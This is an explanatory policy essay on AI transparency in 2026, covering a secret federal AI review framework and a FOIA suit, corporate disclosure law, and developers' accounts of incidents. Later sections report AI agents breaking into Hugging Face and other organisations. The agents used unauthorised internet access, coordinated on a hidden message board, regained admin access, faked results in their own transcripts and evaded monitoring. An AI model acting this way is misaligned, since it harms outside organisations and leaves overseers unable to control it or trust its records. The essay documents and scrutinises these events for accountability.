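President Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the full text, and three parts of section 3 are relevant.

Section 3(a) tells agencies to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for assessing models' hacking abilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models meet it. Section 3(b) tells agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other partners get it, and help choose the "trusted partners" that receive it early. Under Section 3(c), none of this authorizes a compulsory licensing system.

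Only section 3(a) uses the word "classified". There is a reasonable case for secrecy there, because a developer that knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it, and a foreign government would learn which abilities worry the NSA. The framework in section 3(b) is a procedure, and the order requires confidentiality for the models that companies submit but not for the procedure itself.

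The government used its power over models before the framework existed. On June 12 the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an export-control directive, which led the company to suspend its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide. The department lifted the controls on June 30. In late June OpenAI limited its new models to government-vetted partners. A developer deciding in August whether to volunteer would have had these events in mind.

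### Who has seen the framework

On August 3 an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was finished but declined to say what was in it. The official added that the White House would not "broadcast" things to the world merely because they were unclassified, according to *Complaint* (2026) by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government.

The next day officials told a handful of technology firms at a briefing that the framework would stay private. Semafor reported concern in the industry that firms left out of the briefing might not volunteer for reviews they knew too little about. Officials also said they planned a public event to promote the framework.

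People briefed on the meetings leaked some of the framework's contents to the press, and Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) collects the resulting reports. The framework reportedly covers closed models whose advanced capabilities could threaten national security, without clearly defining either term, and excludes open models. During the 30-day review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log access to it and restrict its own employees from using it. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review.

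This is preferential disclosure. The invited firms can prepare a model for review, while a smaller developer can't find out whether its model is likely to be covered or how to become a trusted partner. The public learns even less. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review, or even say that one took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that the company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive". When a company says nothing, readers can't tell whether the government was alarmed by its model, was satisfied with it, or never reviewed it.

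### The request and the first release

On August 7, Protect Democracy sent FOIA requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asks first for the complete text of the framework, and also for the names of participating companies and the legal authority for the program. It requests the same records about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which the government and AI companies coordinate the repair of software flaws.

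ONCD replied that it would need more than the usual 20 working days because of limited resources. On September 1 the group sued all four bodies and asked the court to order a response by September 30. It argued that developers release new models every few weeks, so each one would pass through the secret process before anyone could examine the rules. It also pointed out that OpenAI and outside investigators had published detailed accounts of the Hugging Face break-in within about six weeks, while the government's testers had not explained whether their reviews would look for that kind of behavior.

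The science office soon released 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes them as almost entirely redacted. Marcus could learn little except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

The two sides then agreed to narrow the request to the framework's text, the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, documents identifying trusted partners, and records showing the legal authority for both programs. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration still declined to produce the key documents.

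### What the government withheld in October

On October 30 ONCD wrote on behalf of all four defendants that they had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and were withholding every page. The letter came with a Vaughn index describing each record. The table is based on Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

| Records | Date | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
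|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | July 31 | 7 | 1 (national security), 3 (secrecy under another law), 5 (internal advice and other privileges) |
| Draft executive order on AI security, including discussion of legal authority with Justice Department lawyers | May 24 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI labs which trusted partners may use a model before release | June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3, 4 (confidential business information) |

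The government wrote that releasing the classified material could cause "grave damage to national security". It relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 for Exemption 3, and claimed privileges for the president's communications, internal deliberation and legal advice under Exemption 5. It also said that it could not separate and release any part of any record.

As of its November 6 account, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims. Protect Democracy made its main arguments in September, before it saw the index, so they don't answer every point in it. The group wrote then that it was asking for "the unclassified procedural and contractual architecture" around classified benchmarks and thresholds, not for the benchmarks or thresholds themselves.

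### The finished framework

The claim of internal deliberation looks weakest for the framework, which doesn't seem to be predecisional. Its title sounds final, it is dated one day before the order's deadline, and an official announced its completion three days later. Officials then explained it to companies and presumably began to apply it, which would make its criteria working law.

The government could reply that under *Sierra Club* a final decision must have legal consequences, and a framework that nobody has to join arguably has none. But officials who brief companies on a finished framework seem to treat it as their settled view, a factor that also counted in that case. A company that volunteers accepts real restrictions on its own model.

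Presidential privilege may be harder to overcome, because it can protect final documents as well as drafts. However, in *Center for Effective Government v. Department of State* (2013), a federal judge in Washington ordered the release of a directive on global development that President Obama had signed. It was unclassified, and officials had circulated it well beyond the president's close advisers. Protect Democracy could make a similar argument if officials gave AI companies the text of the framework, but the argument is weaker if they only described it aloud.

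The national-security claim is the most likely to succeed, because judges give a lot of weight to officials' predictions of harm. It is also the hardest to reconcile with what officials said in August. One said that the government need not broadcast unclassified things, which seems to describe an unclassified document. Perhaps the official was careless, the document quotes the classified threshold, or somebody classified it later. The 2009 executive order allows officials to classify a document after someone has requested it under FOIA, but only one document at a time and under the direction of a senior official.

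A classified threshold also wouldn't justify withholding all seven pages. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations* reports the White House's argument that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret, which implies other parts don't. Some details would help a spy, such as where a developer has to store an unreleased model. But section 3(b) of the published order already gives the 30-day period, the role of trusted partners and the purpose of the reviews. Releasing any sentence in the framework that repeats those points can't damage national security, so the claim that no part can be released separately is hard to believe.

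The 2015 act also seems a poor fit. Its FOIA exemption protects information about cyber threats and defenses that companies share with the government, but officials wrote the framework themselves.

### The draft order

The case for keeping the draft executive order secret is much stronger. Staff wrote it nine days before the president signed the final version, and it includes discussion with government lawyers. According to CBS News, Trump had called off an earlier signing because he didn't want the government to slow innovation, so the draft may show options that he rejected. The public has the final order and can judge the decision without the draft.

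Oddly, the government cited only the draft when Protect Democracy asked for records showing the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. The final order invokes the Constitution and the laws of the United States without naming a statute for either program. If the only legal analysis in the files is in a draft that predates both programs, the public has good reason to ask what the agencies are relying on now.

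The public may not be able to find out through FOIA which statutes the government is relying on. In *Electronic Frontier Foundation v. Department of Justice* (2014), the D.C. Circuit let the government withhold a formal opinion from its lawyers because the FBI had not adopted the opinion as its own policy. A short public statement could name the statutes without revealing any lawyer's advice. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, which asked the White House to release the framework, told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law.

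### The messages about trusted partners

The 28 messages went to AI labs outside the government and reported choices that officials had already made. They are neither internal nor deliberative, and the government doesn't claim that they are.

The main business argument for keeping the partners' names confidential is that they come from confidential customer lists that labs gave to ONCD. A lab's full customer list is plausibly a trade secret, but the names on a short list of approved partners are harder to classify. They started as company information, but the government decides which partners to approve, and approval gives some firms an advantage over their competitors. For example, a hospital system and a bank might both be a lab's customers, while only the bank gets early access to a model that finds software flaws.

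Attackers might also target firms with early access to a powerful model, a real concern that mostly disappears once the lab releases the model to everyone. Some of these messages date from June, so officials could review them model by model instead of withholding all 46 pages together.

The index alone shows that officials were clearing companies for early access before they had finished writing the rules. Its first message is dated June 25, more than five weeks before the date on the framework. Outsiders do not know what criteria officials used in those weeks. The index also lists no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. Companies may have joined without written terms, or the search may have missed them.

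### What a facts-only release could have contained

The administration could have published most of what Protect Democracy wanted without revealing a classified benchmark or an option still under discussion.

| Item | What to publish | When |
|---|---|---|
| Steps of a review | All of them, except the security arrangements for storing a model | Immediately |
| Definition of a covered model | A general description, without the classified threshold | Immediately |
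| Rules for choosing trusted partners | The full criteria and how to apply | Immediately |
| Legal authority | A statement naming the statutes | Immediately |
| Trusted partners | The number in each industry, then the names | Names when the model goes on general sale |
| Reviews | The model, the version tested, the dates and any changes the government asked for | On the model's release |
| Test scores outside hacking | Results and methods, as in the DeepSeek report | On the model's release |
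| Hacking scores | A broad rating, then more detail if officials can declassify it | On release, then after a fixed review period |
| Staff advice on whether to ask for a delay | Nothing at first | After the decision, on a fixed schedule |

Suppose that the government reviews an invented model, M, in March, and the lab releases it in April. A notice on the day of release could read:

> The government tested version 2 of Model M from March 2 to March 27. It solved 61 of 100 software tasks and 18 of 40 biology tasks. We are withholding its hacking scores because they are classified, and will review that decision in October. Nine banks and five utilities had early access as trusted partners. The developer strengthened one safeguard at our request before release.

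From the notice, a buyer would know that the government tested the version on sale, and a researcher could compare the software score with the lab's own claim. The notice wouldn't reveal whether officials considered asking for a longer delay. Publishing the same items for every reviewed model would stop officials from choosing only flattering results. The notice would identify the lab, but the lab has just put the model on sale under its own name.

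If the government persuades a lab to abandon a model, there is no release date to trigger a notice, and publishing one could expose the lab's unannounced product. The agency could instead publish twice-yearly totals of models submitted, released, delayed and dropped. With only a few participating labs, people might still guess from the timing of the totals which lab had dropped a model. That risk seems acceptable, because otherwise the public would have no record of the most consequential reviews.

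The best argument against publishing the rules and results is that the reviews are voluntary. A lab that expects the government to publish an embarrassing score may not submit its model, and the government would then learn nothing about it. This argument applies only to the results, because the rules contain no lab's secrets. Publishing the rules might attract more volunteers, since firms that weren't at the August meeting can't volunteer for a process they don't understand. Officials and a lab could agree on what the notice of results will include before testing begins, when neither side knows the score.

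Such agreements last only as long as the officials who make them want them to. CAISI's reports on DeepSeek were careful and apparently uncontroversial within the government, but an instruction from the White House ended the series. A law could require the center to publish a notice for every model it reviews, and require any official who blocks a notice to give a written reason that Congress can see.

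## What companies disclose about incidents and risk assessments

Much of what the public knows about the AI incidents of 2026 comes from the companies themselves. US securities law limits what some of them can withhold, and California's SB 53 requires the largest companies to publish their safety plans and summaries of their risk assessments. Neither law required OpenAI to publish its long August 2026 report on the Hugging Face break-in.

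### Silence and half-truths in securities law

A listed US company must report a cyberattack on a public form, the 8-K, within four business days of deciding that the incident is *material*, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably think it important. The SEC added this requirement in 2023 as Item 1.05 of the form. The company must describe the material parts of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or likely impact on the business. It can leave out technical details of its planned response or of weaknesses in its systems if disclosing them would hamper the repair. If it doesn't yet know some of the required information, it must say so and amend the filing later. The US attorney general can delay publication to protect national security or public safety.

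Item 1.05 therefore separates facts from plans much as the day-30 notice does, but companies can delay its deadline more easily. The deadline runs from the company's own decision about materiality, so three weeks of debate over that decision push the deadline back three weeks. The company must, however, decide "without unreasonable delay".

The rule also covers only threats to the company's own systems and data. If a listed developer's agent broke into another company's server without harming the developer's own systems or data, the developer would probably not have to report it under Item 1.05. The other company might have to, if it was listed and the damage was large enough.

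Regulation FD, the rule against preferential disclosure, applies when a listed company's senior officials, or staff who regularly deal with investors, talk to brokers, fund managers or shareholders who are likely to trade. It doesn't stop a company from briefing a regulator, a supplier or anyone who has agreed to keep the information confidential, so a listed developer could warn a cloud provider about a flaw before telling the public.

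A company's true statement can also violate Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, if it omits a material fact needed to keep it from misleading people who trade the company's securities. The Supreme Court set limits on liability for omissions in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024). Macquarie owned a business that stored fuel, including a heavy oil that an international shipping rule was about to make much less useful. Its filings did not discuss the shipping rule. In early 2018 it announced that customers were storing less, and its share price fell by about 41%. Moab, an investor, sued, arguing that SEC rules had required Macquarie to discuss the threat.

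The U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously that investors can't sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over pure silence, even if another rule required the company to speak. They can sue over half-truths, which the Court illustrated with a child who ate a whole cake and admits only to having had dessert. The SEC can still act against a company that omits required information.

In the earlier example, a developer ran 30 tests after a break-in and its agent behaved well in 24. Investors probably have no claim under *Macquarie* if the developer tells them nothing about the tests, but they may have one if it describes only those 24.

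| Rule | Listed US companies, such as Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | Private companies, as OpenAI and Anthropic were in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Item 1.05 on cyber incidents | Applies | Does not apply |
| Regulation FD | Applies | Does not apply |
| Half-truths under Rule 10b-5 | Applies | Applies when people buy or sell the company's shares |
| Omissions from a registration statement | Applies to new share offerings | Applies once the company offers shares to the public this way |

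The last row matters for any AI developer that wants to list its shares. The Court noted in *Macquarie* that a different statute makes companies liable for leaving required facts out of a registration statement, the document they file to sell shares to the public. Foreign companies listed in the United States, such as the Chinese AI developers Alibaba and Baidu, are generally exempt from Regulation FD and file a different form for cyber incidents.

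### How often AI incidents reach company filings

Listed companies must also describe their main risks in their annual filings. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested whether those descriptions cover the harms AI systems cause. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases, dating from 2016 to September 2026, and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or used the systems involved. Two language models sorted the incidents and the risk passages into the same 24 types of harm. The main model's labels agreed closely with a human coder's on samples of 100 (0.92 for incidents and 0.89 for filings, where 1 is perfect agreement).

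The researchers could compare company filings from before and after 1,901 incidents. They checked whether the company had named that type of harm before the incident and whether it did so in its next filing.

| | Type of harm named beforehand | Not named beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Named in the next filing, or incident reported | 845 (44.5%) | 99 (5.2%) |
| Neither | 7 (0.4%) | 950 (50.0%) |

Companies named the type of harm for 67% of system failures, such as false answers, crashes and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation or damage to the news media. The study attributes this difference to investors' concern with harm that leads to lawsuits, fines or lost sales for the company, since no particular person or group can sue over a weakened press. Coverage has improved, as companies missed 68% of incidents in 2022 but 26% in the first half of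 2026.

The 67% figure overstates how well companies foresaw incidents. When the researchers shuffled the types of harm among each company's incidents in the same year, 54% of system failures still matched a prior warning, compared with 62% in the real data. A company that lists many AI risks will match many incidents by chance, even if it foresaw none of them. The result for harms to society is much firmer, because 1% had a prior warning, compared with 29% expected by chance.

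Companies also disclose very little in their filings about incidents that have already happened. They reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%) and made a specific change to their risk description after another 23. For the 845 incidents whose type the company had named both before and after they happened, it left the passage unchanged in 45% of cases and made only general changes in another 44%. Meta, for example, added AI agents to its list of risks without acknowledging that this risk had already occurred. Allmendinger and colleagues warn that describing a risk as hypothetical after it has occurred can mislead investors, as other half-truths can. They don't claim that these gaps broke the law, since many incidents are too small to matter to investors in a company the size of Alphabet.

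The study leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. The study also takes its incidents from news coverage, so it can't show how companies treat events that no journalist found.

### What SB 53 makes developers publish

SB 53 also applies to private companies, and its duties don't depend on what matters to investors. Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* sets out what developers must publish. The duties are heavier for *large frontier developers*, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including affiliates.

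| Document | Who must produce it | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework: how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks | Large frontier developers | The public |
| Basic facts about a new model, such as its release date, intended uses and restrictions | All frontier developers | The public, by the day of release |
| Summaries of the model's catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Large frontier developers | The public, by the day of release |
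| Summaries of catastrophic risks from models the company uses internally | Large frontier developers, normally every three months | The state's Office of Emergency Services (OES) |

A large developer must follow its own framework. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification for the change. A system card can serve as the model report.

Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as they can without revealing the protected information. A developer could write, "We removed two sentences about an unfixed flaw in our test environment, for cybersecurity." These descriptions amount to a small Vaughn index written by a private company, and the requirement goes further than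 the OES's own duty for its annual report. Developers must also keep the unredacted text for five years, so investigators could later compare the description with what the company removed.

Protecting internal deliberation isn't one of the grounds for redaction, but developers hardly need it to be. The law requires summaries, and a company can leave an embarrassing result out of a summary without redacting anything or explaining the omission. These omissions are limited by a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. The ban resembles the half-truth rule in securities law, but it applies even if nobody traded shares.

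The confidential summaries for the OES create the largest gap. An earlier version of the bill would have made risk assessments for internally used models public, according to a California Legislature analysis, but legislators changed this to confidential summaries. The law also exempts the summaries from public-records requests, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's copy. A developer therefore never has to publish a risk assessment for a model it doesn't release, and the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was unreleased.

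### The Midas Project's complaint

In September 2026 the Midas Project, the nonprofit that tracks changes to AI companies' policies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, describes the complaint. In May OpenAI had published the framework that the law requires. The contents page of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists risk tiers for four dangers:

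- cyber offense
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control

OpenAI committed to giving each new model a tier from one to three in each category, and each tier triggers particular safeguards. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September gave no tiers.

OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" it had complied. It said its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements. It had published assessments under the older framework, including one that put Astra in the highest category for hacking ability. But according to the Midas Project, the older framework includes no assessment of loss of control, the danger that the summer's break-ins had drawn the most attention to.

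OpenAI's answer doesn't make clear whether it assigned the tiers privately or never assigned them. If it assigned them, the law seems to require a summary of the results in the model report. If it didn't, it seems to have broken its own framework, which the law also forbids. OpenAI could argue that the older assessments are equivalent, but that is difficult for loss of control if they don't cover it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. A fixed form in every system card, with a space for each of the four tiers, would have prevented the dispute.

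In an earlier complaint, in February, the Midas Project argued that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards OpenAI's policy required. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the policy's wording was "ambiguous". It read the policy as requiring the extra safeguards only when a model combines high hacking ability with the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed this model lacked. Published commitments are much harder to enforce if companies can decide what their own wording means.

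### OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in

Over six weeks, the public learned in stages how agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and datasets.

Hugging Face was the first to disclose the breach. On July 16 it said that an autonomous agent had broken in and that it didn't know which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI didn't know either, and the next day it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

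On July 21 OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. It named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", and said it had reduced their safeguards to measure their hacking ability. It labeled the findings preliminary and promised tighter controls on its research systems, even if they slowed research, and stronger protections for future tests. In the post, OpenAI didn't give dates for the attack or say whether the agents had broken in anywhere else.

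The earlier statement said that OpenAI's security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". Because this sentence directly follows a description of the attack on Hugging Face, a reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had caught the break-in itself. The later report shows that an internal alert on July 19 concerned the agents' activity on OpenAI's own network, and that staff connected it to Hugging Face only on July 20, using information from Hugging Face. The sentence was true of the alert, but it made OpenAI's monitoring look better than it was.

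Three days later OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date, Fortune (2026) reported. On July 28 it added seven points to its post, disclosing that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services, and a few more accounts in other tests. OpenAI named the third-party software through which the agents had reached the internet, and said it had locked away the pre-release model. On July 29 it added the names of its outside advisers and reviewers. Hugging Face had already published its own 23-page account with exact dates. Forlini (2026) pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI yet knew when the company had realized that its models were responsible.

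One of the seven points was that "no models planned for upcoming release" had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. This was accurate, because GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale and the other model was a research prototype. But Forlini took it to mean that none of the models involved had been intended for release. The August report added that on July 19 another prototype, from the same family as the forthcoming Astra, had regained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI may not have established this by July 28, but the statement would still have reassured customers waiting for Astra more than it should have.

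On August 5, OpenAI staff said at the Black Hat security conference that the agents had been communicating through an improvised message board and that the trouble had started in May. This was the first public sign that the problem predated the break-in. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes the talk.

The 37-page technical report followed on August 26, along with a shorter post. In the report OpenAI gave a detailed timeline and described the damage, which included 41 Hugging Face servers on which the agents had run commands and four private code repositories that they had downloaded. It also disclosed the warnings that staff had missed:

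- In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to the hacking test and advised that they didn't need to stop it.
- On July 5 responders found that agents had taken over an internal service. Hacking tests resumed on July 7, and the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems by July 11.

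OpenAI wrote in the report that some of these early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in its shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote that they "should have". The first wording describes a missed opportunity and the second a mistake, so someone who read only the report would think the company accepted less responsibility than someone who read only the post would.

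| Fact | When it first appeared in OpenAI's written account |
|---|---|
| Its models were responsible | July 21 |
| The agents had used accounts on other services | July 28 |
| The dates of the break-in | August 26, about a month after Hugging Face gave them |
| Staff had seen warning signs in May and June | August 26 |
| The name of one affected service | Withheld; the report calls it "Organization 1" |
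| The instructions the agents received | Not in either August document |
| The review of how staff responded | Still under way on August 26 |

If a listed company had decided on July 20 that such an incident was material, it would have had until July 24 to file under Item 1.05. OpenAI's first post came well before that deadline and described the nature of the incident, but gave few details of its scope and none of its timing.

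The missing instructions matter because they would show whether OpenAI had told the agents which systems were off limits. The test comes with standard templates, but companies can change them. Forlini asked OpenAI about the omission but got no reply. Publishing the prompt would probably help attackers very little, so security is a weak reason for withholding it. Forlini also criticized the technical report for including none of the agents' messages, though OpenAI quoted several in the shorter post.

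The unfinished review is closer to deliberative material, since staff need to speak frankly about their colleagues' mistakes. OpenAI disclosed that on-call staff had let the test continue on June 27, but not what they knew or why they did so. That division is reasonable while the review is under way. But OpenAI set no date for finishing the review and didn't promise to publish the result, so the public may never learn the reasons.

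OpenAI announced measures for security, monitoring of the models' written reasoning, training models to behave, and incident response. Some are specific. For example, responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also said that its largest planned training run of this kind remained on hold. It did not describe the alternatives it rejected, which is normal for a company.

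It is harder to tell which measures were already in place, because the report's "Changes made" section includes tools that OpenAI "is developing" and thresholds it has yet to define. OpenAI could have fixed this without revealing any policy options by marking each measure as finished, started or planned. OpenAI also claimed that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. But it had improved its monitors during the investigation by studying this kind of behavior, so the claim is weaker evidence about how they would handle something new. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, published a separate investigation on the same day.

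### Anthropic's account of its own incidents

OpenAI's first post led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, 2026, describes three cases in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organizations. The models were doing hacking exercises and were told they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company running the tests.

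Anthropic started its review on July 23 and found all three incidents by the next day. It notified Irregular and began contacting the organizations on July 27, and published three days later. It named the models and described the worst damage, which included access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. It withheld the names of the three organizations and nearly all the transcripts, saying it wanted to protect the organizations, and promised to release one lightly redacted transcript within a week.

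It also reported that the incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs it had reviewed. That ratio is reassuring, but the risk to outsiders depended on how many of those runs had an open path to the internet, and the post doesn't give that number.

Anthropic was more open than OpenAI about the instructions it gave its models. It summarized them, admitted that it had set no limits on where the models could look, and thought clearer instructions would likely have prevented the problem. OpenAI's silence about its own prompt is more noticeable by comparison.

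Anthropic also published its view of the cause alongside the first facts, which accident investigators avoid doing. It argued that its incidents, unlike OpenAI's, were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values. As evidence, it noted that its newest model had stopped once it realized that its target was real. An older model, Opus 4.7, complicates that view, because the same post reported that it recognized in all four of its runs that the system was real and kept attacking. Anthropic itself warned against drawing firm conclusions from three cases. Because it published the unfavorable facts with its interpretation, readers could at least dispute that interpretation.

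Anthropic described its review as "proactive," which is accurate but flattering. Nobody had asked it to look, and the two organizations it had managed to reach had noticed nothing. But a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic member of Congress from Texas, points out that the earliest incident went undetected for about three months and the review began two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The letter argues that nothing in Anthropic's answers to Congress suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic had published the dates on which both descriptions rest.

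Anthropic's follow-up, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), also discussed an incident that the UK AI Security Institute had reported on August 4, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately given it internet access. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks after the incidents and that part of it was still on hold. Both companies announced a pause only after it had begun, which kept the option private while they were considering it.

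In September, Anthropic said it would set up a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behavior, beyond what it includes in system cards. This process could uncover incidents even when no scandal prompts a company to look for them. The July review covered only cybersecurity tests and did not uncover the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

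## Checking what has been withheld

Hugging Face had its own logs, so it could check parts of OpenAI's account of the break-in. Readers usually have no such evidence for checking a redacted passage. They have to rely on a description of the passage, on somebody who has read it, or on a later release. Even a perfect check of the redactions may miss the bigger problem of results that are left out without any redaction, as when a developer publishes 24 good test results and omits six bad ones.

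### The Vaughn index

Robert Vaughn, a law professor, asked the US Civil Service Commission for its evaluations of how federal agencies managed their staff. The Commission refused, and told the court in general terms that exemptions applied. In *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), the D.C. Circuit objected that a lawsuit depends on both sides being able to argue their case, but only one side had read the documents. It ordered the Commission to justify its claims in detail, list the documents and tie each exemption to particular passages. Lawyers now call such a list a *Vaughn index*.

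For the coding agent that logged in to another company's server, an entry might read: "Memo, June 30, four pages, from the head of testing to the agency's head, comparing three responses to the break-in. Page 1, a timeline, released. Pages 2 to 4 withheld under Exemption 5." A requester could challenge the withholding without seeing the memo. If the agency announced its decision on June 28, for example, the memo came too late to be predecisional. Critics could challenge the government's October 2026 index of its AI review records on similar grounds, because it listed a framework with a final-sounding title and a date just before the official deadline.

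The index commits the agency to a specific account that a judge can test and later releases can contradict. But the agency writes the descriptions, and a bland one can hide a page's importance. The index also lists only what the agency found. A requester can challenge the search, but the agency has to show only that it searched reasonably, not that it found everything. In some cases, mostly about national security, an agency may refuse to confirm or deny that it has any records, and then it provides no index.

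### Inspection by a judge

A judge can also read the withheld records in private, which lawyers call *in camera* review. In *Mink*, the 1973 case about the Amchitka nuclear test, the Supreme Court held that judges could not inspect classified documents to see whether the secrecy was justified. Congress changed the law the following year, and judges may now examine any record an agency withholds under FOIA, though they often decline when the index is detailed enough. A judge could read the 60 pages that the government withheld in October 2026 in an afternoon.

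When a judge privately inspects withheld records, the public learns that someone outside the agency has compared the text with the exemption, but not whether the text is accurate. A judge who reads "the agent reached 312 accounts" can decide whether the sentence is fact or advice, but can't tell whether the number is right. Judges also hear only the agency's explanation of what the pages mean, and few could tell on their own whether publishing a line of a log would help an attacker.

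Judges have to sample large files. If a judge reads 30 withheld passages chosen at random from several thousand and finds no mistakes, the agency could still have wrongly withheld nearly a tenth of the rest. If 10% of the passages were wrongly withheld, a random sample of 30 would contain no mistakes about 4% of the time (0.9^30 ≈ 0.04).

### Six days at OpenAI

FOIA doesn't cover a private company's files, so a company that wants readers to trust its account has to invite outsiders to check it. OpenAI did so after the Hugging Face break-in. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, in three visits between July 29 and August 16. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

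OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and unedited written reasoning. It also gave them the contents of the improvised message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. From these they worked out that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

The investigators tested whether the transcripts they received were complete. On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 280 that its staff had selected. METR later picked messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. It found the agent for only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and found that the set covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the investigators back and shared 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had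 interacted with the board.

METR ran the test again with 100 random messages. It found the exact command behind 93 of them and the probable author of six more. It estimated that the agents in its final set wrote well over 95% of the messages, though one miss in a sample of 100 is consistent with agents outside the set having written up to about 5%. Many transcripts also lacked some of the agent's activity, so METR estimated that it had a little over 90% of what the agents did on the board.

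Comparing two sets of records that should agree is a good way to check for gaps, but here both sets came from OpenAI. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that hosted it. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the messages, but couldn't rule it out.

The extra data changed the findings. The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had successfully faked some of the command results in their own transcripts. At least 96 transcripts contained such fakes, and as far as METR could see, all the fakes were small tests.

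### What the redaction statement covers

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms of the work. It sent redactions in three rounds, on August 12, 20 and 24, before publication on August 26. METR stated on the report's first page that, except where the text noted otherwise, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions."

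This promise is useful because METR had read the removed material and has a reputation to lose. METR also marked gaps in the text. For example, OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased the others in curly brackets. OpenAI also removed details of how often the agents' working environments had reset, but METR did not consider those details material. OpenAI removed some context about how the main model had been trained and used, and METR noted that gap without saying how much it mattered.

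But the statement covers only what mattered to METR's conclusions, which answered seven agreed questions. A fact that mattered only to some other question could be redacted without making the statement false. The statement also doesn't cover data that METR had not seen. METR could truthfully have made the same statement about its early August draft, when it had seen less than a third of the relevant activity.

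### Who set the limits

OpenAI chose the date range for the transcripts, June 26 to July 13. It told METR that on June 26 a model first gained administrator access to the system that later hosted the message board, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on July 13. Nearly all the transcripts date from July 7 or later. The investigators therefore couldn't examine the unauthorized message boards that agents had used since May, or the attack on OpenAI's own systems that continued after July 13.

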